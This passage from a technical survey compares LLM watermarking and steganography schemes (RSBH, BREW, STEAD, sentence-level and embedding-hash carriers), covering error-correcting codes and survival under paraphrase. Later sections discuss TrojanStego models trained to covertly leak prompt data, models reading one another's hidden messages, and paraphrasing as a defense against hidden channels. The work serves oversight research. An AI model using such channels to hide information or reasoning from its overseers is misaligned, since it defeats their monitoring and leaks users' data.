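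The paraphrase figures may be unreliable. Cycle-Shift scored 42%, which is too far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing to be chance with 400 texts. Something in the test or the decoder must have biased its results, and the same problem could have affected the other schemes.

Xu and colleagues used longer texts, with 32 bits spread over 500 tokens. Their own scheme, MajorMark, divides the vocabulary into 32 groups, one for each payload bit. It finds whether 0 or 1 is more common in the payload and favors every group whose bit has that value. For the shorter payload 110111, it would favor all the groups except the third. The decoder looks for groups whose words occur unusually often. Because at least half the vocabulary is always favored, the model can keep more of the words it would have produced without a watermark.

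With a bias of 2, MajorMark reached 96.7% bit accuracy in unedited text, and an improved version reached 97.8%. In a related test, the whole message was recovered without error 26% of the time when bit accuracy was 96.9%, and 72% of the time when it was 99.1%.

Xu and colleagues also found that shuffling whole sentences left bit accuracy at 93–97%, because these marks depend only on the few tokens before each word. Changing 10% of the characters reduced it to 78–83%, partly because misspelled words split into different tokens. DIPPER reduced the accuracy of every scheme they tested, even at mild settings.

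Several differences between the tests could explain why accuracy after paraphrase was about 60% in one and 50% in another:

| Test | Tokens per payload bit | Strength of the mark | Paraphraser | Bit accuracy after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, main test | about 9 | Low | GPT-5-mini | 49.8–50.9% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, stronger marks | about 9 | Up to high | GPT-5-mini | 50.0–52.4% |
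| *StealthInk*, without Cycle-Shift | 12.5 | Low to very high | DIPPER and PEGASUS | 57.0–63.4% |

A stronger watermark distorts the text more, and the added strength helps most against light editing. Gloaguen and colleagues strengthened the marks until perplexity rose from about 3 to as much as 12. With 20% of the words deleted, this raised the bit accuracy of the binomial scheme without feedback from 71% to 88%. After paraphrase, the stronger marks made almost no difference, and no scheme's bit accuracy exceeded 52.4%.

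The longer text in the *StealthInk* test cannot explain the gap either. Near 50%, the margin over guessing grows with the square root of the number of tokens per bit, so going from 9 to 12.5 tokens per bit would raise accuracy only from 52.4% to about 53%. The paraphraser is therefore the most likely main cause. GPT-5-mini writes much better than DIPPER or PEGASUS at a low setting, and it probably replaces far more of the short word sequences that these marks depend on.

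The generating model may also contribute. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the StealthInk scheme had 84% bit accuracy on unedited text from Llama 3.1 8B but only 49% on text from Qwen3-8B. No experiment has varied the generating model and the paraphraser separately, so exactly how much each contributes is unknown.

More text would not be a practical remedy against a paraphraser like GPT-5-mini. The best result was 52.4% bit accuracy with about 300 tokens. At that rate, a majority vote would need about 450,000 tokens to read each of the 32 bits with 99% accuracy. Even a yes-or-no test for the watermark on the same 300 tokens would detect only about 2% of the marks at a 1% false-positive rate. Pooling more text worked for the green-list marks in the tests by Huo and colleagues because more of the signal had survived paraphrasing. That may be partly because the green list depends on one previous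 token, while the binomial scheme usually depends on three.

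## When do error-correcting codes rescue a message?

RSBH came last after light editing because its mark was too weak to read reliably even in unedited text. An error-correcting code needs mostly correct input, so how much it helps depends on how well the signal carrying the message survives. Stronger watermarks and systems that hide bits in meaning instead of wording both give the code more accurate input.

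### Repairing whole symbols

RSBH uses a Reed–Solomon code, which repairs multi-bit symbols instead of single bits. The encoder treats the payload as a curve and sends more of its points than the reader needs to reconstruct it.

A small version uses symbols from 0 to 6, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 7. To send the payload 3, 2, the encoder computes 3 + 2x for x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives 5, 0, 2, 4. Suppose the reader receives 5, 6, 2, 4. The line 3 + 2x passes through three of these four points, and no other line does, so the decoder changes the 6 back to 0 and recovers 3, 2. Two wrong symbols can make the decoder return the wrong payload. If the reader receives 5, 6, 0, 4, three of the points lie on the line 4 + x, so the decoder returns 4, 1.

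A Reed–Solomon code that turns k symbols into n can correct up to (n − k)/2 wrong symbols, rounded down. A symbol counts as one error whether it has one wrong bit or eight. This suits RSBH because its decoder reads each eight-bit segment as a whole.

In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested RSBH with 20-bit payloads in 200-token texts. RSBH delivered 97.6% of payloads intact, compared with 49.2% for MPAC, which has no error-correcting code. After an attack that mixed marked text with other writing, RSBH delivered 90% and MPAC 32%. Qu and colleagues also proved that RSBH tolerates 17 word or token edits per text on average.

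Besides its code, RSBH has two advantages over MPAC. It reads several bits together as a segment, and it balances the number of tokens per segment. The gap between the two methods therefore does not measure the value of the code alone. The code also adds two redundant segments, which leaves fewer tokens for each of the others. The table shows an estimate of this trade-off for a 32-bit payload in 300 tokens. Adding the code changes the split from four segments of 75 tokens to six segments of 50, and the decoder can then repair one wrong segment. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent and that wrong values look green half the time.

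| Green tokens for the right value | Exact match without the code | Exact match with the code |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31% | 13% |
| 80% | 98% | 96% |
| 85% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

By this estimate, the code does harm when the mark is weak and has no net effect when the mark is strong. The code should help more when damage falls mainly on one segment, but that is unlikely because RSBH scatters each segment's tokens across the text. So most of RSBH's advantage over MPAC probably comes from how it reads and balances its segments.

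### Finding a message that isn't there

A decoder that always returns the nearest valid payload will return one even for a text that nobody marked. A stricter decoder also has this problem if the code is short. In the example with symbols from 0 to 6, 51% of all four-symbol strings are within one symbol of a valid string, so a decoder that repairs at most one symbol would find a payload in about half of all random inputs.

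*Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports these false alarms in tests that replaced 10% of words with synonyms. RSBH flagged about 97% of marked texts but also more than 90% of unmarked ones. MPAC flagged every marked text and about half of the unmarked ones.

Kim and colleagues also tried rejecting weak matches. For RSBH, every threshold that reduced false alarms reduced correct detections by about as much, which is no better than guessing. The score they used may explain this. In an unmarked 200-token text with six segments, choosing the best value for each segment would make about 74% of the tokens green by chance. If a strong mark made 95% of tokens green, about 86% would still be green after an editor replaced a tenth of them. Counting green tokens should therefore distinguish marked text from unmarked text.

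Their own system, BREW, accepts only one particular codeword in each block of text. By default, it spreads six payload bits over 31 tokens with a BCH code, a common type of code for correcting scattered bit errors. This one can correct up to seven. Every block carries the same payload, disguised differently each time using the key. The detector first takes a vote among the blocks to estimate the payload, then works out which codeword each block should contain and counts the blocks that match. To handle insertions and deletions, it repeats the process with the text shifted by up to five tokens in either direction.

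A random 31-bit string has a 10.6% chance of being close enough to some valid codeword, but only a 0.17% chance of being close enough to the right one. The next table gives results for three code lengths in 200-token texts. Kim and colleagues replaced 5% or 10% of words with synonyms that take up more tokens, and counted a text as marked if at least one block matched. The last column is calculated for random text and assumes the detector knows the right codewords in advance.

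| Tokens per block | Payload bits | Marked texts detected (5% / 10% replaced) | False alarms (5% / 10% replaced) | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 99% / 100% | 94.5% / 93% | 92% |
| 31 | 6 | 93% / 71% | 8.5% / 11% | 10% |
| 63 | 7 | 71% / 30.5% | 0% / 0.5% | under 0.1% |

Short blocks are easy to recover but easy to match by chance. With longer blocks, chance matches almost never happen, but an insertion is more likely to fall inside a block and shift the bits that follow.

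The close agreement between the last two columns suggests that these tests compared each block with a codeword known in advance. A detector that had to estimate the payload from the same text could not rely on one match, because the block that supplied the estimate would also match it. Requiring two matching blocks would give a false alarm rate of about 3% with the 31-token code, but would miss more marked texts.

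With a stronger mark, BREW detected 96.5% of marked texts at a 2% false-alarm rate after an editor replaced 10% of words with synonyms. The main drawback is the small payload, since six bits can distinguish only 64 users. Spreading a longer payload across different blocks would leave fewer repeats of each part.

A designer could also reserve part of the payload for a fixed pattern. If unmarked text decodes to random bits, each fixed bit halves the false-alarm rate, so seven of them reduce it to 0.8%. A 32-bit payload would then have 25 bits left, enough to identify about 33 million users. The checksum in Fleshman's steganography scheme provides the same kind of protection.

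### Treating some bits as doubtful

BREW reads every token as a definite 0 or 1, although some tokens are much better evidence than others. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) extended it with soft decoding, which accounts for each bit's reliability. An ordinary green-list bias makes this difficult, because the same bias can produce a nearly certain bit at one position and a very doubtful one at the next.

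CORE-BREW changes the bias at each token so that the chance of writing the intended bit is always the same. If m is the model's own probability of choosing from the correct list and p is the target, the bias is

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(m / (1 − m)).

A target of 80% requires a bias of 1.4 when m is 50% and 3.6 when m is 10%. If the required bias would distort the text too much, or the model gives nearly all the probability to one token, CORE-BREW leaves the position unmarked and treats it as an erasure.

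At a target of 80%, a 31-token block has about six wrong bits on average before anyone edits it, and BREW's code can correct at most seven. Soft decoding can sometimes correct more. The decoder tries different values at a few of the least reliable positions and runs the ordinary BCH decoder on each version. If nine bits are wrong and two of them are at erased positions, one version has both erased bits right, which leaves seven errors that the decoder can repair.

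CORE-BREW gives all marked tokens equal weight because every marked token has the same target, so its extra information comes mainly from the location of the erasures. Soft decoding generally improved detection at low false-alarm rates and payload recovery after word edits and paraphrase, including in a comparison with hard decoding on the same marks. However, the marked text is less predictable under the model, and the detector has to run the model to find the erasures. Edits also weaken the method, because the detector gives a replacement word the same confidence as an original one and because edits can change the probabilities that determine which positions look like erasures.

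When bits shift position, how the decoder measures distance can matter more than how reliable each bit is. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a watermark that assigns each possible payload a codeword in a precomputed list and decodes by finding the nearest codeword. Its main version uses Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. One missing token therefore counts as one error instead of misaligning every later comparison. In most settings, the scheme delivered 24-bit payloads at a very high rate in texts as short as 127 tokens. The list has about 17 million entries for a 24-bit payload, and each extra bit doubles it. A version with a BCH code needs no list and can carry longer payloads, but it is less accurate and less robust.

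### A similar code on two carriers

None of these codes can recover a message carried by a text's surface wording if a paraphraser has replaced most of that wording. Xiong and colleagues compared similar codes on tokens and on whole sentences, and their results are the clearest evidence that the carrier matters more than the code.

Both systems use fountain codes, which can produce as many redundant blocks as the sender wants. Each transmitted block combines a few payload blocks with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the payload blocks are A = 101, B = 011 and C = 110, and the sender transmits:

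- A, which is 101
- A XOR B, which is 110
- B XOR C, which is 101

The reader combines A with the second block to get B, then combines B with the third to get C. With more combinations available, the reader can lose several blocks and still recover everything. Wrong blocks do more harm than missing ones. If the reader receives A as 100, B becomes 010 and C becomes 111, so one wrong bit corrupts all three payload blocks.

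This is why the code made the token-level method ADG less accurate after moderate editing. It also raised ADG's error rate after paraphrasing from 39.3% to 55%, which is no better than guessing.

The sentence-level system starts with a large collection of ordinary sentences that the writer and reader share. The program uses an embedding model to divide them by meaning into eight groups, divides the chosen group into eight smaller ones, and then repeats this once more. Each choice can carry three bits, so a sentence holds up to nine transmitted bits, or about three payload bits with threefold redundancy. The writer picks a sentence from the final group, and the reader computes its embedding to identify the group. The error rate after paraphrase was 0.4%.

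Another test on the sentence carrier separates the effect of the code from that of the raw errors. Xiong and colleagues raised the number of groups at each level from 8 to 16, which replaced the 512 final groups with 4,096 smaller ones. A slight change in meaning can then push a sentence into the wrong group.

| Carrier | Paraphrase error without the code | Paraphrase error with the code |
|---|---|---|
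| Tokens (ADG) | 39.3% | 55.0% |
| Sentences, 8 groups per level | – | 0.4% |
| Sentences, 16 groups per level | – | 32.1% |

These rates count each missing bit as half an error. The finer division made the message unreliable and increased the payload by only about 3%, from 0.130 to 0.134 bits per token. A sentence-level carrier can therefore also produce more errors than the code can correct if its groups are too small.

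The token and sentence systems also differ in other ways. The sentence system numbers its blocks to prevent desynchronization, and its performance fell sharply without this numbering. With numbering but no fountain code, few bits were wrong but some were missing. The fountain code recovered the missing bits. Twofold redundancy kept errors from word edits below 10%, and threefold redundancy nearly eliminated them.

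Encoding and decoding each took about 1.5 seconds per bit. The sentences read naturally because they come from the shared collection, but the payload determines each one's topic, so together they may not form a coherent text. A human reader might notice this, even though automated detectors did little better than chance. The paraphraser was Parrot, a small model from 2021. A stronger model that merges or reorders sentences would be a harder test, because the numbering depends on sentence order.

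### Hashing a message's meaning

Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, have the model write new text instead of choosing from a fixed collection. Their program prompts the model for the next message in a conversation and computes the message's embedding. A keyed hash function then turns the embedding into one or more bits. If these don't match the bits the writer wants to send, the program generates another message. The reader recovers the payload by computing the same hash.

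A simple hash divides the space of embeddings with a random boundary and assigns 0 to one side and 1 to the other. The PCA hash instead places the boundary across a direction in which typical messages differ most. Perry and colleagues measured the error rate before any error correction by having a language model paraphrase 1,000 messages and checking how often the hash changed. They then repeated the test with unusually long messages from one continuing conversation.

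The table uses these error rates to estimate what simple repetition would add for an eight-bit payload, assuming independent errors. The last row applies the same calculation to the binomial watermark after GPT-5-mini paraphrased the text.

| Carrier | Bit error rate after paraphrase | Exact match without coding | Exact match with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA hash, separate messages | 8.4% | 50% | 85% |
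| Random hash, separate messages | 12.4% | 35% | 71% |
| PCA hash, continuing conversation | 16.2% | 24% | 56% |
| Random hash, continuing conversation | 22.9% | 12% | 32% |
| Binomial watermark | 49.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Changing the carrier raises the exact-match rate from almost zero to between 12% and 50%. Repetition then raises it further, but the same repetition does not help with the watermark.

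Perry and colleagues tested the full system on 20 texts with three-bit payloads and an error-correcting code. It recovered every payload after a paraphraser rewrote up to half of the message blocks. When the attack replaced words in half of the blocks with synonyms, recovery fell to 95%, partly because some replacements, such as "non" for "not", changed the meaning. These results are encouraging, but with only 20 texts, even perfect recovery is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

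They also built a token-level system that tests for a separate watermark for each payload bit. Its recovery rate fell quickly once synonyms or paraphrase affected more than 5% of the text. With a weak mark, it would need about 8,000 tokens to deliver three bits reliably. The embedding system needed about one-hundredth as many tokens per bit.

The main drawback of hashing is the number of attempts it takes. One bit took two to three attempts on average, and each additional bit in the same message roughly doubles the number, so eight bits at once would take about 256. With one bit per message and GPT-4o-mini as the writer, a byte cost less than one cent on average. Sometimes almost every plausible reply had the wrong hash, so the program stopped after spending ten cents and sent the wrong bit, leaving the error-correcting code to repair it.

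### What a meaning-level carrier achieves alone

The system in *Semantic Steganography* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a useful comparison because it has no error-correcting code. It encodes the payload in the people, places and things that a sentence mentions, which the paper calls entities. For example, the payload may select "Las Vegas", and the model then writes a sentence about it. Each sentence carried about 28 bits on average.

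After GPT-4 paraphrased the sentences, the system decoded 42% of those with one entity and 21% of those with four. Arithmetic coding on tokens decoded none. Changing the carrier alone therefore made some messages recoverable, though not reliably.

If each entity failed independently, sentences with four entities would decode only about 3% of the time. The actual rate of 21% suggests that failures tend to occur together, with some sentences keeping every entity and others losing several. Redundancy would therefore be more useful across sentences than within one, especially if a checksum identified the failed sentences.

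### When the carrier and code need each other

Repetition fails in many steganography schemes because each token depends on all the earlier ones. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this dependence by using a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time, in no fixed order.

Tokens that the model fills in during the same step do not depend on one another. STEAD puts the same payload bits into at least three of them. If an editor has changed one, the decoder uses the majority value to restore the original token before it reconstructs the next step. The decoder can also use the shared key to recompute tokens that carry no payload bits and repair any that have changed. When an insertion or deletion has moved a token, the decoder looks for it at nearby positions.

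The researchers tested the model and the redundancy separately, using Discop as the steganography method for comparison. In the strong attack, they replaced 10% of the tokens, inserted three and deleted three.

| Model | Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Qwen) | Discop | Tokenization ambiguity only | 95.5% of payloads intact |
| Diffusion (Dream) | Discop | Tokenization ambiguity only | 0% of payloads intact |
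| Ordinary (Qwen) | Discop with 20 copies of each bit | Strong attack | 2.6% of bits correct |
| Diffusion (Dream) | STEAD | Strong attack | 83.4% of bits correct |

Switching to a diffusion model without adding redundancy made Discop worse, because its decoder works only if each token stays at its exact position. Embedding twenty copies with the ordinary model barely helped, because a single edit made the later copies unreadable. STEAD worked because repetition could repair errors at independent positions before they spread. Nearly all the bits it failed to recover were missing rather than wrong, so an additional code across several texts could treat them as erasures.

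This reliability takes up nearly all of the available capacity. In the strong-attack test, a 512-token text carried about 24 payload bits, and across different settings STEAD used only about 1% of the model's entropy. Encoding took 1 to 2.6 seconds per bit. The formal guarantee covers only about one edited token in a 512-token text, although recovery declined gradually as more tokens were edited.

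STEAD's results vary considerably between tests. In the STEAD paper's tests, more than 80% of bits were correct after an attacker had replaced 10% of words with synonyms. Xiong and colleagues used different prompts and a mixture of word edits, and measured a 42% error rate after moderate editing. They could not decode any of the STEAD texts after paraphrasing, as expected, since STEAD still stores every copy of a bit in the wording, which paraphrasing changes.

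## How accurately do models transmit codes they have learned?

In STEAD, a separate program applies the rules of the code exactly. A model that uses a code it has learned has to apply the rules itself, so it can write wrong bits even if nobody changes the text afterwards.

### Wrong bits and lost payloads

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) measured this accuracy in models trained to leak information from their prompts. Each prompt contained a 32-bit payload, which the model had to hide in an ordinary answer. A simple program read the bits, so the errors came from the model that wrote the answer. The table gives the results for two fully trained models, with payloads that neither had seen in training. The last column is calculated from the bit accuracy.

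| Model | Prompts | Bit accuracy | Exact match | Exact match if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Used in training | 99.2% | 87.4% | 77% |
| Llama 8B | Unfamiliar | 97.1% | 56.1% | 39% |
| Ministral 8B | Used in training | 96.3% | 78.0% | 30% |
| Ministral 8B | Unfamiliar | 92.1% | 59.7% | 7% |

The models performed almost equally well on new payloads and payloads from the training data, which suggests that they had learned a general rule instead of memorizing answers. They did much worse on new prompts, scoring 56%, compared with 87% on prompts from the training data. In their abstract, Meier and colleagues describe the 87% as a result for held-out prompts, but their detailed figures contradict this.

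*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) reports exact-match rates of only 17% to 63% for the same code. But those rates are for new prompts, on which Meier and colleagues measured similar rates of 15% to 60% across fully and lightly trained versions of the two models.

Larger models were no more reliable overall. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) reports 99.1% bit accuracy and 82% exact match for a lightly trained Llama with 70 billion parameters, and 99.4% and 90% for the 8-billion-parameter version with the same training.

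Even the weaker of these results on familiar prompts is far better than the 68% to 76% bit accuracy of four watermarks Gloaguen and colleagues tested on unedited text. The learned code also used one token per bit, while the watermarks used about nine. However, Gloaguen and colleagues chose settings that barely affected text quality, whereas learning the code damaged the models' other abilities. In Westphal and colleagues' tests, average scores on four general benchmarks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points.

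### A few texts contain most of the errors

Wrong bits cluster in a minority of texts, so more payloads arrive intact than would if errors were independent. On familiar prompts, Llama delivered 87% of its payloads intact, while independent errors would have left 77% intact (0.992 to the power of 32). Ministral delivered 78% intact, compared with 30% if errors were independent. Failed texts averaged 5.4 wrong bits for Ministral and 2.0 for Llama, compared with the 1.7 and 1.1 that independent errors would produce.

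The partial predictability of the payloads does not explain the gap. Each represented four lowercase letters, so 12 of the 32 bits never changed and there were only 456,976 possibilities, or about 19 bits of information. Even if the models always wrote those 12 bits correctly and made all their errors in the other 20, independent errors would still give exact-match rates of about 77% and 30%.

Clustering may occur because a model loses its place in the payload and gets about half of the remaining bits wrong, or because an answer ends too early. At one bit per token, a payload needs at least 32 tokens. Ministral's answers averaged 70 tokens, compared with 147 for Llama, so some of Ministral's may have been too short.

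Models that hide messages by following written instructions, without special training, make clustered errors when their texts are too short. In one test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, the rules gave every letter of a message a fixed place in the text. Claude-Haiku-4.5 put the right letter in 82% of those places and got the whole message right in 262 of 400 texts (66%). If errors were independent, a ten-letter message would be entirely correct only about 14% of the time. Of the 138 failed texts, 90 were too short to hold the message.

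Errors do not always cluster this strongly. In a related test of the *TrojanStego* code on new prompts, Westphal and colleagues found that Ministral wrote 98.3% of bits correctly and delivered 64% of payloads intact, only slightly more than the 58% expected if errors were independent. Llama delivered 40% intact, compared with an expected 34%. The extreme clustering in Meier and colleagues' Ministral results may therefore depend on how they trained or tested the model.

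Most of the errors that Westphal and colleagues measured occurred because the model's most probable token was the wrong one. At a temperature of zero, a model always writes its most probable token, so random sampling plays no part, but between 1.7% and 5.2% of bits were still wrong. Raising the temperature to 0.7, a typical setting for conversation, lowered bit accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

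Tokenization ambiguity can add errors on the reader's side. To measure them, Westphal and colleagues converted existing passages to tokens, back to text, and to tokens again. In instruction texts, this changed at most 0.015% of the bits, far fewer than the models got wrong. In Wikipedia passages, it changed 7.3% of the bits with Llama's tokenizer and none with Ministral's. If errors occurred independently at the 7.3% rate, only about 9% of 32-bit payloads would be read correctly, even if the model wrote every bit correctly. But these Wikipedia passages have unusual spacing around punctuation, which may have inflated the rate.

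### Why separate texts help more than extra copies

When errors cluster, three copies of a payload are likely to fail together if they are in one text, but usually not if they are in separate texts. Meier and colleagues tested separate texts by collecting several answers that carried the same payload and taking a majority vote on each bit. The table shows the share of payloads recovered intact.

| Model | One answer | Three answers | Five answers |
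|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fully trained | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 8B, lightly trained | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Ministral 8B, fully trained | 78% | 97% | 99% |
| Ministral 8B, lightly trained | 66% | 87% | 99% |

The reader does this voting, so the results do not show that a model has learned to correct errors. The results also depend on the same payload being present each time the model writes an answer.

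The 97% for the fully trained Ministral is further evidence that errors cluster. If its errors were independent, a vote over three answers would recover only 88% of payloads. A simple mixture fits the measurements better: 6.4% of texts fail completely, with half of their bits wrong, and another 15.6% have a single wrong bit. This mixture gives the measured bit accuracy and exact-match rate for single answers.

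In this mixture, copies within one text can correct the single errors but not the complete failures, so no number of copies could raise exact match above about 94%. A vote over three separate texts recovers about 96% of payloads, because two complete failures seldom occur together and the vote is still right after one complete failure if the other two texts are correct. A vote over five texts recovers about 99%. Both figures are close to the measured ones, although other mixtures might fit equally well.

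The calculation assumes that the texts fail independently. If some payloads were much harder to write than others, all the texts carrying them would tend to fail, and voting would help less. The calculation fits the results well, which suggests that most failures depended little on which payload the text carried.

Another weakness of extra copies within an answer is that accuracy falls as the answer continues. Longer answers in the *TrojanStego* tests carried more copies of the payload, and Meier and colleagues measured accuracy at these later positions separately.

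| Fully trained model | First 32 bits | Next 32 bits | Following 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 99.2% | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 96.3% | 88.8% | 81.4% |

Meier and colleagues expected some decline because a model has to continue from its own earlier text, which adds noise and differs from its training data. For Ministral, the decline cancels most of the benefit of repetition. Even if errors in the three copies were independent, a majority vote would reduce the bit error rate only from 3.7% to 3.0%, because the two weak copies outvote the good one when both are wrong. For Llama, the same vote would reduce it from 0.8% to about 0.1%.

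### Longer payloads and further training

The models' accuracy depended heavily on how closely a task resembled their training. The lightly trained Llama wrote 99.4% to 99.9% of bits correctly in payloads of 8 to 32 bits. With payloads of 40 to 64 bits, longer than any in its training, its accuracy fell to 80–89%. A model that wrote the first 32 bits equally well and guessed the rest would score about 90% at 40 bits and 75% at 64. These scores are similar to the measured range, so the model may have lost most of its ability to follow the code after 32 bits.

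Wahle reports that a version of Llama trained on payloads of 8 to 64 bits handled that whole range well, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond 64 bits. The models could therefore learn to write longer payloads, but they did not generalize to lengths outside their training data.

Changing the prompt could lower accuracy as much as lengthening the payload. When Meier and colleagues surrounded the payload with unrelated text, Ministral's bit accuracy fell from 96% to 71%. Replacing the word that introduced the payload made little difference. The long surrounding text may have made it harder for the model to find or copy the payload, in which case the errors began before it had written anything. Redundancy in the answer cannot repair such errors, because every copy would repeat the same misread payload.

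Further training on ordinary examples erased the code. After about 1,500 examples, bit accuracy fell from 96% to 65%, and the reader recovered no payload intact. By the capacity formula for flipped bits, 32 bits read at 65% accuracy carry only about two bits of information. After 7,000 examples, both Llama and Ministral were at 50%, so no error-correcting code could have recovered anything. Further training would not erase a watermark run by a separate program, because it leaves the program's rules unchanged.

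### When another model has to read the message

A program read the payloads in the *TrojanStego* tests, but two models communicating unaided would also need to read each other's messages. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* tested how well instructed models can do this. It gave three models the encoding rule and 158 texts from which a program could reconstruct the hidden message. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts itself, which may have given it an advantage.

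The researchers then used 72 texts by Gemini to separate the two steps of reading. A reader first extracts a sequence of symbols from the text and then converts them into the message. Both weaker readers did much better when the researchers supplied the correct symbols.

| Reader | Messages recovered from its own symbols | Messages recovered from the correct symbols |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
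| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 25 of 72 | 56 of 72 |

Extracting the symbols was therefore the main difficulty, although Claude also made errors when converting them. In a separate test, Claude recovered 5 messages without instructions explaining how to extract the symbols and 57 with them. GPT-5.4-mini improved only from 16 to 30. With the instructions, it recovered 22 messages that it had missed without them, but missed 8 that it had previously recovered.

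These models were not trained to read the codes, so a trained reader might make far fewer mistakes. But even if the writer and reader each got only 5% of bits wrong, independently, the combined error rate would be 9.5%. A 32-bit payload would then arrive intact about 4% of the time, compared with 19% if the reader made no mistakes.

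## What does paraphrase leave of learned codes, compared with watermarks?

In unaltered text, the fully trained models in the *TrojanStego* tests wrote 92% to 97% of bits correctly, even on unfamiliar prompts. Paraphrase is a much harder test, leaving low-distortion watermarks at about 50% bit accuracy. Experiments on whether learned codes do better use different measures, such as exact match, bit error rate and a reader's accuracy at some task, but converting them all to bits of information per 1,000 tokens makes them roughly comparable.

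### A paraphraser between encoder and decoder

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt ran an encoder, a paraphraser and a decoder in sequence on 256 general instructions and 254 math questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo did the paraphrasing, while many of the encoders used the stronger GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker paraphraser because a model that can read a hidden message might also preserve it. In one version of the test, the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only the information relevant to answering it.

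Paraphrase almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt express this as at most 3 bits per kilobyte, or about 12 bits per 1,000 tokens if a token averages four characters. The paraphrased math answers were nearly as good as the originals, but performance on the general instructions fell by 8%.

These estimates come from exact match. Roger and Greenblatt measured the share f of n-bit payloads that arrived without a single error, and assumed that all other payloads arrived completely scrambled. For payloads of more than a few bits, the information per answer is then about

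fn − H(f),

where H is the same entropy function as in the capacity formula for flipped bits. If 8% of 30-bit payloads arrive intact, for example, the result is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 bits per answer.

The assumption of complete scrambling can make the estimate much too low. Suppose each bit of a 30-bit payload has an independent 10% chance of being flipped. Only 4% of payloads then arrive intact, so the exact-match formula gives about 1 bit per answer, while the capacity formula for flipped bits gives 16. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their method underestimates capacity, but they got similar results with two other approximations, so the bias was probably small for their schemes. It could be large for a code with many scattered errors.

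Exact match also depends on the decoder. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, a program could reconstruct the hidden message from 168 of 7,200 texts where the decoder model had missed it. Those messages would look lost in an estimate based on the model's answers, although the information was still in the text.

An average of 2 bits per answer can also mean that a few payloads arrive intact while most are lost. One of Roger and Greenblatt's schemes hid 30 bits at a time and still averaged 2 bits after paraphrase, which by their formula means that about one payload in 12 arrived intact. They attribute this to cases where the decoder detects the payload and the paraphraser does not. If each detects 90% of payloads, independently of the other, 9% get through. With a checksum to identify the intact payloads, a reader could use such a channel far more easily than one in which every bit is slightly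 better than a guess.

### Why hand-built schemes stood in for learned ones

Roger and Greenblatt wanted to know how much hidden information could survive paraphrase if a model learned to encode it well. Training models to do this would have been expensive and might have missed strategies that later models could discover with longer training. They instead built the strongest encoding schemes they could and let them call language models without limit. If these schemes are at least as good as anything a model could learn, the amount of information they retain after paraphrase is an upper limit for learned codes.

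Two of the schemes were adapted watermarks. One uses the payload to choose the green list, and the decoder tries the list for every possible payload and picks the one that fits the text best. The other also gives the groups of words similar total probabilities. Neither kept more than 1 bit per answer after paraphrase. Only schemes that relied on written instructions to a model exceeded 1 bit, and those lowered the quality of the answers most. One of them had a version that checked its answers for suspicious features and replaced any that failed with ordinary answers. This version still averaged 2 bits, with only a small loss of quality.

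The upper limit holds only if the hand-built schemes are better than learned ones. Roger and Greenblatt give reasons to think they are, since programs can run long computations exactly and share a key. But they describe their schemes as quite simple and note that an advanced model might exploit irregularities in language that no human designer would think of.

The limit also depends on what the paraphraser can safely change. If an answer illustrates an idea with an unusual example, a weak paraphraser may be unable to replace it with one that works as well. In program code, it may be unable to determine whether two steps can be swapped without breaking the program. Roger and Greenblatt expect this problem to grow if the best available model becomes much more capable than the best model that people trust to paraphrase its output.

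Later designed schemes have passed the limit of 3 bits per kilobyte under other paraphrasers. Some of these schemes are sentence-based and lose few bits because paraphrase preserves most of the meaning. The limit therefore describes the schemes and paraphraser of 2023 and should not be used as a general limit on learned codes.

### A trained model and 13 paraphrase prompts

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026), a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested a model that had learned to hide bits. The model hid random 128-bit payloads at about 1.8 bits per token, so each took about 71 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 then paraphrased the texts with 13 prompts, ranging from minimal edits to structural rewrites. The bit error rate rose from 12.8% to 48.7%.

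The next table applies the capacity formula for flipped bits to both rates. The two rows between them show how quickly information is lost as errors increase.

| Bit error rate | Information left per 1,000 tokens | Fewest tokens for a 128-bit payload |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 807 bits | 159 |
| 30% | 214 bits | 600 |
| 40% | 52 bits | 2,450 |
| 48.7% | 0.9 bits | 146,000 |

At a bit error rate of 12.8%, a good error-correcting code could deliver a payload in a little over twice the original length, but at 48.7%, even an ideal code would need a text longer than many novels.

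The 12.8% in the abstract may be the error rate with the gentlest prompt, in which case the code survives light paraphrase well and the claim that paraphrasing "destroys the channel" applies only to heavier rewriting. It may instead be the rate in unaltered text, in which case every prompt could have done serious damage. Errors in unaltered text would not be surprising, since iMEC, a designed scheme based on the same theory, also decodes some bits incorrectly, as Yan and Murawaki note.

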